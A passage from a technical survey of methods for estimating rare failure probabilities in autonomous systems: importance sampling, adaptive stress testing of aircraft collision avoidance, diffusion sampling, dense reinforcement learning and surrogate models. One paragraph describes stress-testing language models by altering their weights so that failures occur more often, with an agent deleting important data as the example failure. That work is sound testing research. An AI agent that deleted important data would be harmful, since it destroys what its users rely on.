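Importance sampling can give a wrong estimate without any sign of it in the results. Suppose the crosswalk tester assumes a single boundary and draws only step-out distances below 16 m, in proportion to their probability under p. After 100 runs, the estimate is about 0.0011, with an apparent error of 4%. If the detector also has the blind spot from the earlier example, between 22 and 23 m, the true failure probability is about 0.0057, five times the estimate. The apparent error does not reflect this because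 it is calculated from the spread among the sampled runs, none of which fell in the blind spot.

In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) measured this effect on a balancing pendulum that can fall left or right. The pendulum fell about twice in 100,000 runs. Over ten trials of 50,000 runs each, the cross-entropy method found only one direction of fall. Its estimates were 54% too low on average, with a spread of only 5%, so a tester who repeated the procedure to check the answer would have become more confident in a wrong result.

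Their own method chooses each disturbance according to the current state of the system. It pushes a leaning pendulum further in the same direction, so one proposal covers falls to either side. The average error shrank to −4%. This works because both failure modes follow the same rule, which may not be true of unrelated failure modes.

Another remedy is a mixture proposal, which combines several simple distributions so that each can cover a different failure mode. Adding more distributions isn't always enough. On a test problem with three failure regions, Gao and Karniadakis found that the improved cross-entropy method with a mixture of three distributions did not find one of the regions, and its probability estimate was off by 24%, with a spread of 7%. With six distributions, the error was 31%. They then drew the early batches from a heavy-tailed distribution, which produces extreme scenarios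 much more often than a normal distribution. This reduced the error to 8%, with a spread of 15%.

A *defensive mixture* draws a share α of the runs from the tester's chosen proposal and the rest directly from p. Every possible failure then has some chance of appearing, and no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). If half of 1,000 crosswalk runs come from p, about two of them land in the blind spot on average, and the chance that none does is about 10%. But if the proposal misses a failure mode with a probability of one in a million, the 500 runs from p will almost certainly miss it too.

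Bounded weights also make a guarantee possible. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

P ≤ P̂ + √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7W ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

where V is the sample variance of the weighted results and W = 1/(1 − α) is the largest possible weight. The bound holds for any finite number of runs and any choice of proposal, even one that misses a failure mode.

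Because of the last term, the bound requires many runs when failures are very rare. With α = 0.5 and 95% confidence, that term is about 17/n even if no run fails. Showing that a failure probability is below one in a million therefore takes at least 17 million runs, whereas 3 million random runs without a failure would support the same claim. The method does better when failures are more common. In a cruise-control test with a failure probability of 0.00845, the gap between the bound and the true probability shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n, compared with about 1/√n for random testing. On a simulated quadrotor with a failure probability of about 0.0137, a million runs gave a bound of 0.0138, against 0.0143 for random testing. Dietrich and colleagues attribute the method's limits there to a proposal that missed some of the failures.

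### Many disturbances and unstable weights

When a search chooses a disturbance at every time step, the weight of a run is the product of the ratios p/q for all the steps, so small mismatches between p and q compound. Suppose that each disturbance follows a normal distribution and that the proposal shifts its mean by 0.3 standard deviations without affecting the outcome. With 10 disturbances, 1,000 weighted runs give about as much information as 400 unweighted ones. With 100 disturbances, it takes about 8,000 weighted runs to match a single unweighted one, because a few very large weights dominate the estimate.

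Delecki and colleagues tested problems of this size. Their crosswalk problem has 500 disturbances per run, five at each of 100 time steps, and the cross-entropy method's estimates were 22% too low on average. On a ground-collision system for the F-16 fighter jet, with 1,200 disturbances, they were 63% too high on average, with a spread of 175%. The state-dependent proposal had average errors of −2% and 6%. It does better because it learns one rule for all the time steps, which leaves far less to estimate.

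Subset simulation avoids the problem because it uses no weights of this kind, which helps to explain why splitting handled the rocket's 100 gusts. Another approach is to keep importance sampling but adapt it with fewer runs of the full simulator. *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2026) uses a surrogate model for most of the runs, on problems with up to 100 dimensions.

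### Failures without a graded score

Subset simulation and the cross-entropy method both rely on the failure score to rank safe runs. In the dark-clothing example, every safe run had the same score, so there is no intermediate threshold to set, and any choice of the worst 10% of a batch without failures is arbitrary.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem for language models, where a failure may be a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether an agent deleted important data. The perfect score for an unfinished run would be the probability that it will end in failure. But at the start of the run, that score is the overall failure probability, so calculating it is as hard as the original problem.

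One method separates the definition of failure from the signal that guides the search. It slightly alters the language model's weights to make a failure more likely, using a smooth substitute for the failure event that gives a gradient even when no failure has occurred. The altered model serves as the proposal distribution, and the original model provides the probabilities p for the importance weights. Training also limits how far the altered model departs from the original, to keep the importance weights stable.

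Yang and colleagues tested this method on more than 300 events with known probabilities, using models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. In one set of tests, for events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling, with training included. With 128 samples per estimate from the smaller model, 95% of estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value. These estimates are imprecise, but 128 random samples would almost certainly have contained no failures. The method requires access to the model's weights, so testers who must treat the system as a black box can't use it.

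## Adversaries trained to cause failures

A learned adversary observes the simulation as it runs and picks each disturbance based on what has happened so far, whereas most of the methods in the previous section choose a whole scenario or sequence of disturbances before the run starts. Over many runs, the adversary learns which choices bring the system under test closer to failure. Developers usually train it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its choices to increase that reward.

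### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing trains an adversary to find the most likely failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, set it up as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions in which the next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. The state s is everything in the simulator at that moment, and the action is a disturbance x. The adversary receives:

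- log p(x | s), the logarithm of the disturbance's probability density, at each step while the run continues
- a fixed reward R, zero or more, if the run ends in failure
- −d if the run ends without a failure, where d is the miss distance.

The reward uses logarithms so that probabilities, which are multiplied over a run, can be added like other rewards. If the disturbances are independent, the density of a whole run is the product of the densities at each step, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. The run with the largest sum therefore has the highest density. As long as failing is rewarded more than not failing, the run with the highest total reward is the most likely failure.

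Suppose a sensor error pushes a car sideways at each of ten steps. Each error follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the car crashes if the errors add up to 10. Apart from a constant, the log-density of a run is −½Σx². A single error of 10 lowers the adversary's reward by 50, but ten errors of 1 lower it by only 5. The steady drift is e⁴⁵ times as likely as the single jump, so an adversary that maximizes its reward will produce the drift.

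A run without errors receives no penalty, so an adversary with no incentive to cause a crash would leave the car alone. A fixed penalty for ending safely provides that incentive, and the distance term ranks the safe runs, as other failure scores do. But the distance term can also stop the search before it reaches a crash. If R is zero and each unit of remaining distance adds half a point, ten errors of 0.5 leave the car 5 units short of a crash and give a penalty of 3.75 points, 1.25 for the errors and 2.5 for the distance. That is less than the 5 points for crashing. The tester needs a large enough R, or a fixed penalty on top of the distance, to give the crash the lower penalty.

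### Near misses between aircraft

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace TCAS, the existing collision-avoidance system. Both systems issue instructions to pilots to climb, descend or hold level when another aircraft comes too close. The agency supplied the software in compiled form, so the adversary had no access to its internal state. The adversary chose seeds for the simulator's random-number generator. Each seed determines one disturbance because it fixes the random draws that follow, and replaying the same seeds returns the simulation to the same state.

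To search the seeds, the researchers used Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm best known from Go programs. Its tree records the seeds tried at each step. In every run, the algorithm favors branches that have scored well, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it finishes the run with random seeds and uses the total reward to update the scores along the path. It also limits how fast new seeds join the tree, because otherwise it would almost never try the same seed twice.

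In the main experiment, two aircraft approached each other, and the adversary controlled how the pilots flew wherever the system's instructions left them a choice. The probabilities came from a statistical model fitted to radar data from US airspace. The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 starting situations, using 2,000 runs for each situation. With three aircraft and 1,000 runs per situation, it found one in 25 of 100. In a separate two-aircraft comparison, random testing given the same computing time as the search found no near mid-air collisions. Where the search found no failure, nobody can tell whether none was possible or the search missed one.

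In one failure, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond. The aircraft told to climb was by then the lower one, and it climbed toward the other. With three aircraft, failures came from the messages that each pair exchanges to avoid choosing the same direction. In rare cases, all three received conflicting messages and followed the same climb rate. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem and were working on it. Many of the other failures required very unusual flying, such as a pilot who at first maneuvers against the instruction.

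The researchers also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and rewarded the adversary when one failed and the other didn't. Of 2,700 starting situations, 10 led to near collisions only under ACAS X and 22 only under TCAS. The results became part of the certification case for ACAS X, which the aviation standards body RTCA accepted in September 2018.

### Mode collapse

Adaptive stress testing looks for a single optimum, so it tends toward mode collapse. *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) argues that with enough training, the method's top results will all be minor variations of one failure. Testers can restart the search from many situations, as in the aircraft work, but a search tree built for one situation is useless for another.

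The two NASA researchers also point out that the method doesn't give the probability of failure. It reports the probability density of one exact sequence of disturbances, which is tiny for almost any long run, including ordinary ones. The altitude-crossing failure above had a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, which a reader could easily mistake for evidence that the risk is negligible.

To fix this, they train a neural network that outputs an adversarial disturbance for any state, starting each training run from a different situation. They then use the network to build a proposal distribution for importance sampling. At each step, the simulation draws from the original disturbance model with 5% probability, and otherwise from the same distribution shifted by the network's output. Weights correct for the shift, as in the previous section.

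They tested this on a simple problem with a known failure probability. An unsteered aircraft drifts toward a runway in gusty wind and fails if it lands too far to the left or right. The true failure probability is 4.0 × 10⁻¹³, so random testing would need about 2.5 trillion runs to see one failure. After 25,000 training runs and 10 million sampled runs, the method estimated 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, 19% too low, with a standard error of 42% of the estimate. The network had learned both failure modes because some starting positions were nearer to one side and some to the other.

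That is far fewer runs than random testing needs, but 10 million is still far too many for a slow simulator, and this problem had only ten steps. Lipkis and Agogino report that estimates get worse over longer runs and that a partly trained adversary consistently gives estimates that are too low. The adversary alone can still help find failures. In a test of ACAS sXu, the version for small drones, they trained an adversary that caused a near collision in 97% of runs.

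### Diffusion-based failure sampling

Another way to avoid mode collapse is to stop maximizing a reward. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) trains a diffusion model, the kind of generative model behind many image generators, to produce sequences of disturbances. During training, the computer adds random noise to example sequences in small steps, and the model learns to undo each step. It can then start from pure noise and produce a new sequence. The model also takes a failure score as an input, so the tester can request sequences that should bring the system to a given distance from failure.

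Training proceeds in rounds:

1. Draw sequences from the disturbance model, run them, and train the diffusion model on the sequences and their scores.
2. Set a threshold on the failure score that the worst 30% or 50% of the runs pass.
3. Request new sequences with target scores spread evenly between the threshold and failure, and run them.
4. Move the threshold to match the worst part of the new batch, and retrain on the least safe runs collected so far.
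5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the threshold reaches failure.

A diffusion model produces more varied failures than a reward-maximizing adversary because it learns to imitate all the runs that the tester keeps. Suppose that a car drifts left in 60% of its failures and right in 40%, and that the single most likely failure is on the left. Every failure on the right gives the adversary a lower reward than the best one on the left, so further training removes the right-hand failures. If 40% of the runs kept for the diffusion model drift right, a model that never produces such runs imitates the data badly, and training corrects it.

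Ideally, the model produces failures in the same proportions as they occur under p, which would make it the perfect proposal q* from the previous section, but in practice it only approximates q*. After the first round, the model generates the new sequences and the method doesn't reweight them, so the model may never find a failure mode if the early batches contain no runs near it.

Delecki and colleagues compared the methods on five problems. The table shows the two with the most disturbances, a simulated lunar lander and the ground-collision system of an F-16. Each method had 100,000 runs for training. Coverage is the share of 1,000 true failures that have at least one generated run close by. The cross-entropy method used a mixture of two normal distributions.

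| System | Method | Runs that fail after training | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander (400 disturbances) | Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% |
| | Diffusion sampling | 67% | 88% |
| | Cross-entropy method | 0% | none |
| F-16 (1,200 disturbances) | Adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.2% |
| | Diffusion sampling | 69% | 98% |
| | Cross-entropy method | 42% | 34% |

On the lander, the adversary caused failures more often than the diffusion model but reproduced almost none of the variety of the true failures. To measure that variety, the researchers first had to find the true failures. The lander fails only about once in 1.8 million runs, so they made 2 billion random runs, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core. Nobody could do that with a slow simulator, so a tester using one will usually not know how much a sampler has missed.

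The original method works for a single starting situation. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) extended it to varied starting positions and speeds at an intersection, with a separate diffusion model for each direction from which a second car could arrive. When the second car came from the direction with the rarest failures, about one in 690,000 random runs failed, compared with 21% of the model's runs. For the direction with the most common failures, the model needed 90 hours of training to reach a failure rate of 0.5%, only about six times the random rate. The cross-entropy method reached 1.3% there but covered 48% of the true failures, compared with 90% for the diffusion model. A sampler that includes less typical failures also produces more safe runs.

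### A commercial trucking system

Until recently, researchers had tested these methods mainly on simple driving software. In July 2026, *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, by Hailey Warner and colleagues, reported a trial of adaptive stress testing and diffusion sampling on commercial software from Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company. In the main scenario, a vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway, and the searcher adds an error to the truck software's estimate of that vehicle's position. A collision counts as a failure. The car-following formula common in academic studies led to collisions in 40.1% of random runs, while the commercial planner had none in 2,000.

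When a run ended safely, the adversary received a fixed penalty plus a penalty proportional to the smallest distance between the vehicles. The diffusion model was trained on 500 random runs and then on 500 runs it generated itself.

| | Random testing | Adaptive stress testing | Diffusion sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | none | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Training time | none | 8.9 hours | 13.0 hours |
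| Collisions during training | none | 87.7% | 2.4% |
| Evaluation runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Evaluation time | 26.2 hours | 5.5 hours | 3.9 hours |
| Collisions in evaluation | 0% | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Average log-probability | not comparable | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Computing cost per collision in evaluation | no collisions | $0.023 | $0.52 |

The diffusion sampler's 3.1% corresponds to nine collisions, four of which the truck could no longer have avoided by braking. Random testing produced no failures in 2,000 runs, which is compatible with a failure probability of up to about 0.15% at 95% confidence, so the sampler raised the rate at least 20-fold. The log-probabilities for random testing cover the whole run, so they can't be compared with those for the other two methods, which stop at the collision.

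The adversary's collisions took much less computation to find but required much less likely noise. Their average log-probability was lower by about 1,380, a factor of roughly 10⁶⁰⁰ in density. The method is designed to find the most likely failure, but the adversary had not found it, since the diffusion sampler found failures with higher log-probability. In 1,000 runs, the adversary had learned to cause crashes reliably, but not with plausible noise.

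The settings affected this balance. In a preliminary sweep, raising the fixed penalty for safe runs from 500 to 10,000 increased the collision rate from 45% to 96% but lowered the average log-probability from −2,465 to −5,360. Warner and colleagues chose 5,000 for the main experiment. The learning rate, which controls how much the network changes after each batch, had an even larger effect. At the default value, 96% of runs ended in a collision, but at about three times that value or a sixth of it, only 3% did.

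At $1.20 per hour of computing, training cost about $11 for the adversary and $16 for the diffusion sampler. These figures exclude the sweep, which tried 15 combinations of settings with 300 runs each. That is 4,500 runs, more than twice as many as random testing received. With a slower simulator, a tester might not be able to afford a sweep like this, and without one could get results like those at the wrong learning rates.

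The adversary also showed mode collapse, meaning that its failures all followed a similar pattern. The noise that caused the crash moved the perceived vehicle to the left, but the adversary often shifted it to the right first, which was unnecessary. To describe the pattern, the researchers applied principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which data vary most, to 300 of the failures. The errors along the road fell into three groups. The researchers turned each group back into a typical noise sequence and replayed it, and the truck collided in every scenario they tried. The trained adversary also caused a collision in all 200 runs in which the cut-in distance was 5 m longer or shorter than in training, so the weakness was not limited to one exact situation.

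The likelihoods depend on the noise model, which Warner and colleagues wrote as an upper limit on sensor error rather than fitting it to measurements from real sensors. The error along the road has a standard deviation of 1 m plus 2% of the distance to the other vehicle, and the sideways error has a standard deviation of 0.2 m plus about 0.6% of that distance. They argue that the truck should be at least as safe with any sensor within this limit as it is in the simulation.

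The argument works for the size of the errors but not for how long they last. The model draws a new error at every time step, so an error that stays on the same side for several seconds is extremely unlikely, but a badly calibrated sensor produces such errors all the time. A search that weighs failures by this noise model would give a very low probability to a failure that is common on the road. Lipkis and Agogino point out more generally that ignoring even a small correlation between time steps can make a real failure mode impossible to discover.

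### Dense reinforcement learning

An adversary that learns from whole runs spends most of its training on moments when nothing dangerous can happen. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) removes those moments from the training data. At each time step, a criticality measure cautiously estimates the chance of a crash within a short period, such as the next second. The method deletes the steps where this estimate is zero or negligible and joins the remaining ones, as if each critical moment led directly to the next. The reward for a crash then passes back only to the decisions that could have contributed to it.

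In the first experiment, an adversary controlled the eight vehicles nearest to a self-driving car. Each vehicle had 33 possible actions every tenth of a second, and the adversary earned 20 points for a crash and nothing otherwise. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress. The dense version used the same learning algorithm but dropped 99.3% of the time steps, including every step of 80.5% of the runs, and learned to raise the crash rate. This fits the curse-of-rarity theorem described earlier, which implies that dropping those steps also removes about 99.3% of the variance in the training signal.

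The main experiment estimated the crash rate in normal traffic. The surrounding vehicles drive naturally most of the time, but at selected moments one of them makes a dangerous maneuver with a probability that the network has learned. Importance weights correct the estimate for these maneuvers. The reward is zero for a run without a crash and negative for a crash, with a larger penalty when the crash has a larger weight. A crash has a large weight when the adversary produces it too rarely compared with normal traffic, so the adversary learns to produce such crashes more often, which makes the estimate more precise.

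Feng and colleagues measured the speed-up by counting the tests needed to bring the 90% confidence interval within 30% of the estimated crash rate on either side. In the basic case, each test was a 400 m drive on a two-lane highway, and the car crashed in about 1.58 of every 10 million tests in natural traffic. Random testing needed 190 million tests, which agrees with the earlier formula's requirement of (1.645/0.3)², or about 30, crashes at that crash rate. Testing with the trained traffic needed 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer. The speed-up was between 940 and 2,300 times in seven highway settings, with drives of up to 25 km, and about 2,400 times at a simulated German roundabout.

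These factors compare the number of tests needed after training and exclude the runs used to train the adversary. The trained traffic caused crashes about 20,000 times as often as natural traffic, but the number of tests fell only 2,100-fold because the crashes carried very unequal weights.

The highest reported speed-up, about 100,000 times, comes from tests with a real car on two tracks in Michigan. As the car drove, a computer added virtual traffic to its software's input. It needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with 25 million and 21 million for natural traffic. The larger numbers must have been calculated, since nobody could run that many tests on a track.

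The method depends on how well the criticality measure identifies dangerous moments. If a car's camera fails to detect a truck on an otherwise quiet road, a measure based on positions and speeds may classify the moment as safe. Traffic behaves naturally at moments classified as safe, so the estimate could still include the resulting crash, but the method would find it no faster than random testing. The experiments varied traffic and road shape but not weather or lighting, so they did not test for such failures.

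### A replication with a different result

Reinforcement learning does not always beat random testing. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (2022), by Haq, Shin and Briand, reported that its adversary, MORLOT, beat random testing. The system under test was TransFuser, a neural network that drives from camera and laser-scanner data and then topped the public ranking for the CARLA simulator. MORLOT controlled a vehicle in front, a pedestrian and the weather to try to make TransFuser break six requirements, such as staying in its lane and avoiding collisions.

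Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated the experiment and found a flaw in the comparison. Under the default setting in the published code, random testing counted a collision only if the calculated distance between two objects reached zero. MORLOT also used the simulator's collision sensors, which often registered a crash while the calculated distance was still slightly above zero. The program therefore missed collisions that random testing had caused.

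The researchers ran each method 20 times on three routes, for four hours each time. The table gives the average number of violations per four-hour session.

| Route | MORLOT | Random testing, default setting | Random testing, with collision sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 1.70 | 6.20 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 5.50 | 15.35 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 1.10 | 5.30 |

Giamattei and colleagues reproduced the original result with the default setting. When both methods used the sensors, the researchers found no significant difference in how many of the six requirements each method broke or how quickly it broke them.

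They traced MORLOT's poor performance to two causes. The first was its use of Q-learning, which keeps a table of how good each action is in each state and improves an entry whenever the same state comes up again. MORLOT described a state by 19 variables, most of them continuous, such as positions and speeds. It almost never saw the same state twice, so the table kept growing and MORLOT learned very little. The second cause was that MORLOT always attacked the requirement not yet broken that had the highest current reward. This was often the rule against hitting fixed objects such as traffic signs. The car frequently passed close to these objects, which made the reward high, but in the main experiment it never hit one. MORLOT therefore broke the easy requirements first and wasted the rest of its time on this one.

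For their extension, the researchers gave the adversary a single goal, a collision with the vehicle in front, and replaced the table with a deep Q-network, a neural network that can apply what it learned in one state to similar ones. They also ended each run once the car had overtaken the other vehicle. Q-learning with the same single goal still did no better than random testing. The deep Q-network caused about twice as many collisions as random testing on the straight and right-turn routes, but fewer than random testing on the left-turn route.

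The adversary's reward caused its problem on the left turn. At every step, the adversary received 1 divided by the distance between the vehicles, plus a million points for a collision. Collisions were rare, so it mostly learned from the distance reward and steered the other vehicle to stay close to the car. On the right-turn route, this tended to make the vehicle hit a roadside obstacle and block part of the lane, and TransFuser ran into it. On the left turn, staying close seldom led to a collision. Random testing did better there because its small steering changes largely canceled out, so the vehicle went nearly straight ahead into an obstacle at the start of the curve and stopped in the car's way.

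Random testing may also have been hard to beat in the replication because failures were less rare there. It caused at least five violations per four-hour session, but none in the aircraft comparison or the truck study. An adversary needs time to learn, and the deep Q-network did only about as well as random testing for its first 50 minutes. That is a large part of a four-hour session when random testing is already finding failures.

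Giamattei and colleagues suggest rewarding the estimated probability of a collision instead of the distance, describing states by relative positions, and giving the adversary larger actions such as a complete lane change. Lipkis and Agogino still use distance, but they reward the adversary at each step only for the change in distance to failure. Over a run, these changes add up to the total distance gained, so the adversary earns nothing extra for staying close without causing a failure.

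## Surrogate models that replace simulator runs

Training an adversary still requires running the full simulator, often thousands of times. A surrogate model quickly predicts what a run would show, so a tester can check thousands of scenarios in seconds and run the simulator only on those that look dangerous. But the surrogate first has to learn from simulator runs, and if it wrongly predicts that a failing scenario is safe, the tester may never simulate that scenario.

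### What a surrogate can stand in for

A surrogate can replace different parts of a run:

- the failure score: from the scenario parameters, it predicts a number such as the smallest distance to a pedestrian
- the verdict: it predicts whether the run will fail, or how likely that is
- one costly component: for example, it predicts which objects the car's detector would report, so the simulator doesn't have to generate sensor data
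- the simulator's physics: a simple formula or a learned model moves the vehicles.

A surrogate for the score or the verdict is extremely fast because it skips the whole run, but it has to learn from outcomes alone how the entire system behaves. It also goes out of date whenever the developer changes the driving software. A surrogate for the detector stays valid when only the planning software changes, and the simulated car still drives step by step. A low-fidelity simulator can also serve as a surrogate, and *SimFusion*, by Sorokin and colleagues, compares this approach with a learned surrogate.

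### The Gaussian-process loop

A Gaussian process predicts the score of an untested scenario from the scores of similar ones, and also gives the uncertainty of each prediction. Bayesian optimization uses both numbers to choose the next run:

1. Run a few scenarios and record their scores.
2. Fit the Gaussian process to all the runs so far.
3. Choose the next scenario with an *acquisition rule*, a formula that combines the predicted score and its uncertainty.
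4. Run that scenario, add the result to the data and return to step 2.

The fit depends on a *kernel* k(a, b), which gives the covariance between the scores of scenarios a and b. It is large when the scenarios are alike. Let X be the scenarios already run, y their scores, and m(x) the score that the tester expects at x before any runs. The prediction μ and its variance σ² for a new scenario x are then

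μ(x) = m(x) + k(x, X) K⁻¹ (y − m(X))

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) K⁻¹ k(X, x)

where K is the matrix of covariances between every pair of past runs. The prediction starts at the expected score and moves by an amount that depends on how far past runs differed from expectations. Similar runs count more, and K⁻¹ keeps two nearly identical runs from counting twice. The variance starts at its full value and shrinks near past runs. With a fixed kernel, it depends only on where the tester has run the simulator, since y does not appear in the second formula.

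In the crosswalk example, suppose the car drives at 11.2 m/s, the pedestrian walks at 1.0 m/s, and the tester searches step-out distances from 10 to 28 m. Runs at the two ends give scores of −1.0 and +12.4. The tester expects a score of 0 with a standard deviation of 10, and assumes the correlation between the scores at two distances falls as exp(−gap/20 m). The score at 15 m then has a correlation of 0.78 with the first run's score and 0.52 with the second's. The formula gives weights of 0.68 and 0.25, so the predicted score is 0.68 × (−1.0) + 0.25 × 12.4, or about 2.4, with a standard deviation of 5.9.

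A common acquisition rule picks the scenario with the lowest μ − 2σ, which is roughly the worst plausible score. Among whole-meter distances, that is 15 m, where the value is about −9. At 19 m the prediction is more uncertain but also higher, so the value is about −8. In the simulator run at 15 m, the car stops 0.4 m from the pedestrian and scores −0.6, a failure. After refitting, the model predicts +0.3 at 16 m, where the true score is +0.4, and its predicted score crosses zero at about 15.6 m, the true boundary. Three runs were enough because there is only one parameter and the score falls steadily toward a single boundary.

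### A runway detector tested in 999 runs

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) adapted this loop to systems that report only whether a run failed. The system under test was a neural network intended to help an autonomous aircraft land by finding the runway in camera images. A flight simulator generated the images from scenarios that varied in two parameters, approach angle and distance to the runway. A run counted as a failure if the network missed the runway.

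With only yes-or-no results, the Gaussian process predicts the log-odds of failure, and a logistic function converts these into a probability f(x) between 0 and 1. Each round uses three acquisition rules and makes one run for each:

- Exploration picks the scenario with the largest uncertainty, favoring likely scenarios in the early rounds.
- Boundary refinement picks the scenario with the highest f(x)(1 − f(x)) plus a small bonus for uncertainty. The product peaks where the predicted chance of failure is 50%. This rule also favors likely scenarios at first.
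- Failure sampling draws a scenario from the disturbance model p(x), restricted to the region where the surrogate predicts failure.

After 333 rounds, 571 of the 999 runs had ended in failure, compared with about six expected from random testing. To estimate the failure probability, the researchers applied the finished surrogate to a grid of 250,000 scenarios and divided the sum of p(x) over the predicted failures by its sum over the whole grid. This gave 0.0058. At that failure rate, random testing with 999 runs would have a relative error of about 41%.

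Nobody knows the detector's true failure probability, so the error in its estimate has not been measured. The estimate settled after just over 400 runs, but a stable estimate can still be wrong, as the cross-entropy method's was on the balancing pendulum. The estimate also comes entirely from the surrogate's predictions, with no importance weights to correct for errors in them. For systems whose outcomes vary from one repeat to the next, the method instead weights the observed outcomes.

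On three artificial problems with known answers, the estimates after 999 runs were within 1% of the true values. To check how much the acquisition rules contributed, Moss and colleagues fitted the same Gaussian process to scenarios they had chosen in advance, either at random or evenly spread. This gave errors of 26% to 58% on the first problem, 17% to 27% on the second and 0.3% to 10% on the third.

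Another test used only 90 runs on a problem with two separate failure regions. Boundary refinement alone gave an error of 94%, because without exploration it can use all its runs on one region. Exploration alone gave an error of 4.4%, and all three rules together gave 3.6%. Adding the other two rules to exploration made the estimate only slightly more accurate, but it raised the share of runs that found a failure from 4% to 30%.

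### Neural surrogates inside an evolutionary search

An evolutionary search maintains a population of scenarios, combines and mutates them to make new ones, and keeps those with the worst scores. It normally has to run every new scenario in the simulator. *Testing Advanced Driver Assistance Systems using Multi-objective Search and Neural Networks* (Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues, 2016) used neural networks to avoid some of those runs.

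The researchers tested a commercial system that warns drivers about pedestrians, varying the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting position (two coordinates), direction and speed. The search used three scores: the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian, the smallest distance between the pedestrian and the warning zone, and the shortest time to collision. The researchers trained one neural network to predict each score and measured its typical error. The search skips a new scenario if it would not make the next generation even with the most dangerous plausible scores.

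This reduced the number of simulations per generation from 10 to 7.9. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues calculated that the search would select the same scenarios as before about 97.5% of the time, because each true score has a 2.5% chance of being more dangerous than its optimistic prediction. But each generation has 30 such scores, three for each of ten new scenarios. If the errors are independent, there is only about a 47% chance that none of the 30 is more dangerous than its optimistic prediction, although an error doesn't always change which scenarios are selected.

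In 40 repeats of 150 minutes each, the search with surrogates gave somewhat better results on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Its worst repeat was much better than the worst repeat without surrogates, which matters to a tester who has time for only one. Both versions found situations that the company's engineers had not found by hand, in which the system missed a pedestrian or reacted very late.

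Generating the training data took far more computing time than the surrogates saved. The networks were trained on 1,000 simulations of about two minutes each, or 33 hours of computing, while one 150-minute search has time for about 75 simulations. The surrogates cut the simulations per generation from 10 to 7.9, which saves about 20 simulations per search, so it takes about 50 searches to make up for the training simulations.

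The best type of surrogate varies by system. In *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023) trained seven types at once, including Gaussian processes, neural networks and random forests. At each step, they used whichever had the smallest average error on runs held back from training. If the predicted score is +8 and the average error is 2, the true score probably lies between +6 and +10, so the method records a pass without running the simulator. If the prediction is −1, the range of −3 to +1 includes both failure and success, so the simulator runs and the surrogates learn from the result.

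The researchers compared the surrogates on 12 requirements for control software that runs in under a second, because the same comparison on their slow network system would have taken more than a year. When they chose among the seven types of surrogate, they mislabeled 1.43% of scenarios, compared with 1.99% for the best single type. They also labeled at least 33% more scenarios in the same time than with most of the single types. The researchers then used the labels to learn simple rules for when the system fails. Across 16 requirements, including four for slow systems, 72% of the failures these rules predicted were real, compared with 57% for rules learned from random testing.

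However, if the errors follow a normal distribution, about 42% of them are larger than the average error. A scenario whose predicted score is just far enough above zero to skip the simulator then has about a 21% chance of being a failure. These misclassifications are concentrated near zero, and the overall rate stays low because most scenarios score far from it.

### How much screening saves

The simplest way to use a surrogate is to screen a large set of candidates and run only the ones it flags in the simulator. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 candidates would fail, and that the surrogate has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flags 80 of the 100 failures and 495 of the 9,900 safe candidates, so the tester runs 575 scenarios and finds 80 failures. Random testing would need about 8,000 runs, or about 14 times as many, to find the same number of failures.

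Training the surrogate also takes simulator runs, which reduces the saving. If training used 1,000 runs, the total is 1,575 and the saving falls to about fivefold. If it used 7,425, there is no saving. Once trained, the surrogate can screen further candidates without more training until the system under test changes.

In general, if a share P of the candidates fail, and the surrogate has recall r and false-alarm rate f, then screening reduces the runs needed per failure by a factor of

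r / (rP + f(1 − P))

As failures become rarer, this factor approaches r/f, which is 16 in the example. Meanwhile, it takes more and more runs to collect examples of failure for training:

| Share of candidates that fail | Saving from screening, without training | Random runs needed for 10 training failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.9 times | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 15.8 times | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.0 times | 1 million |

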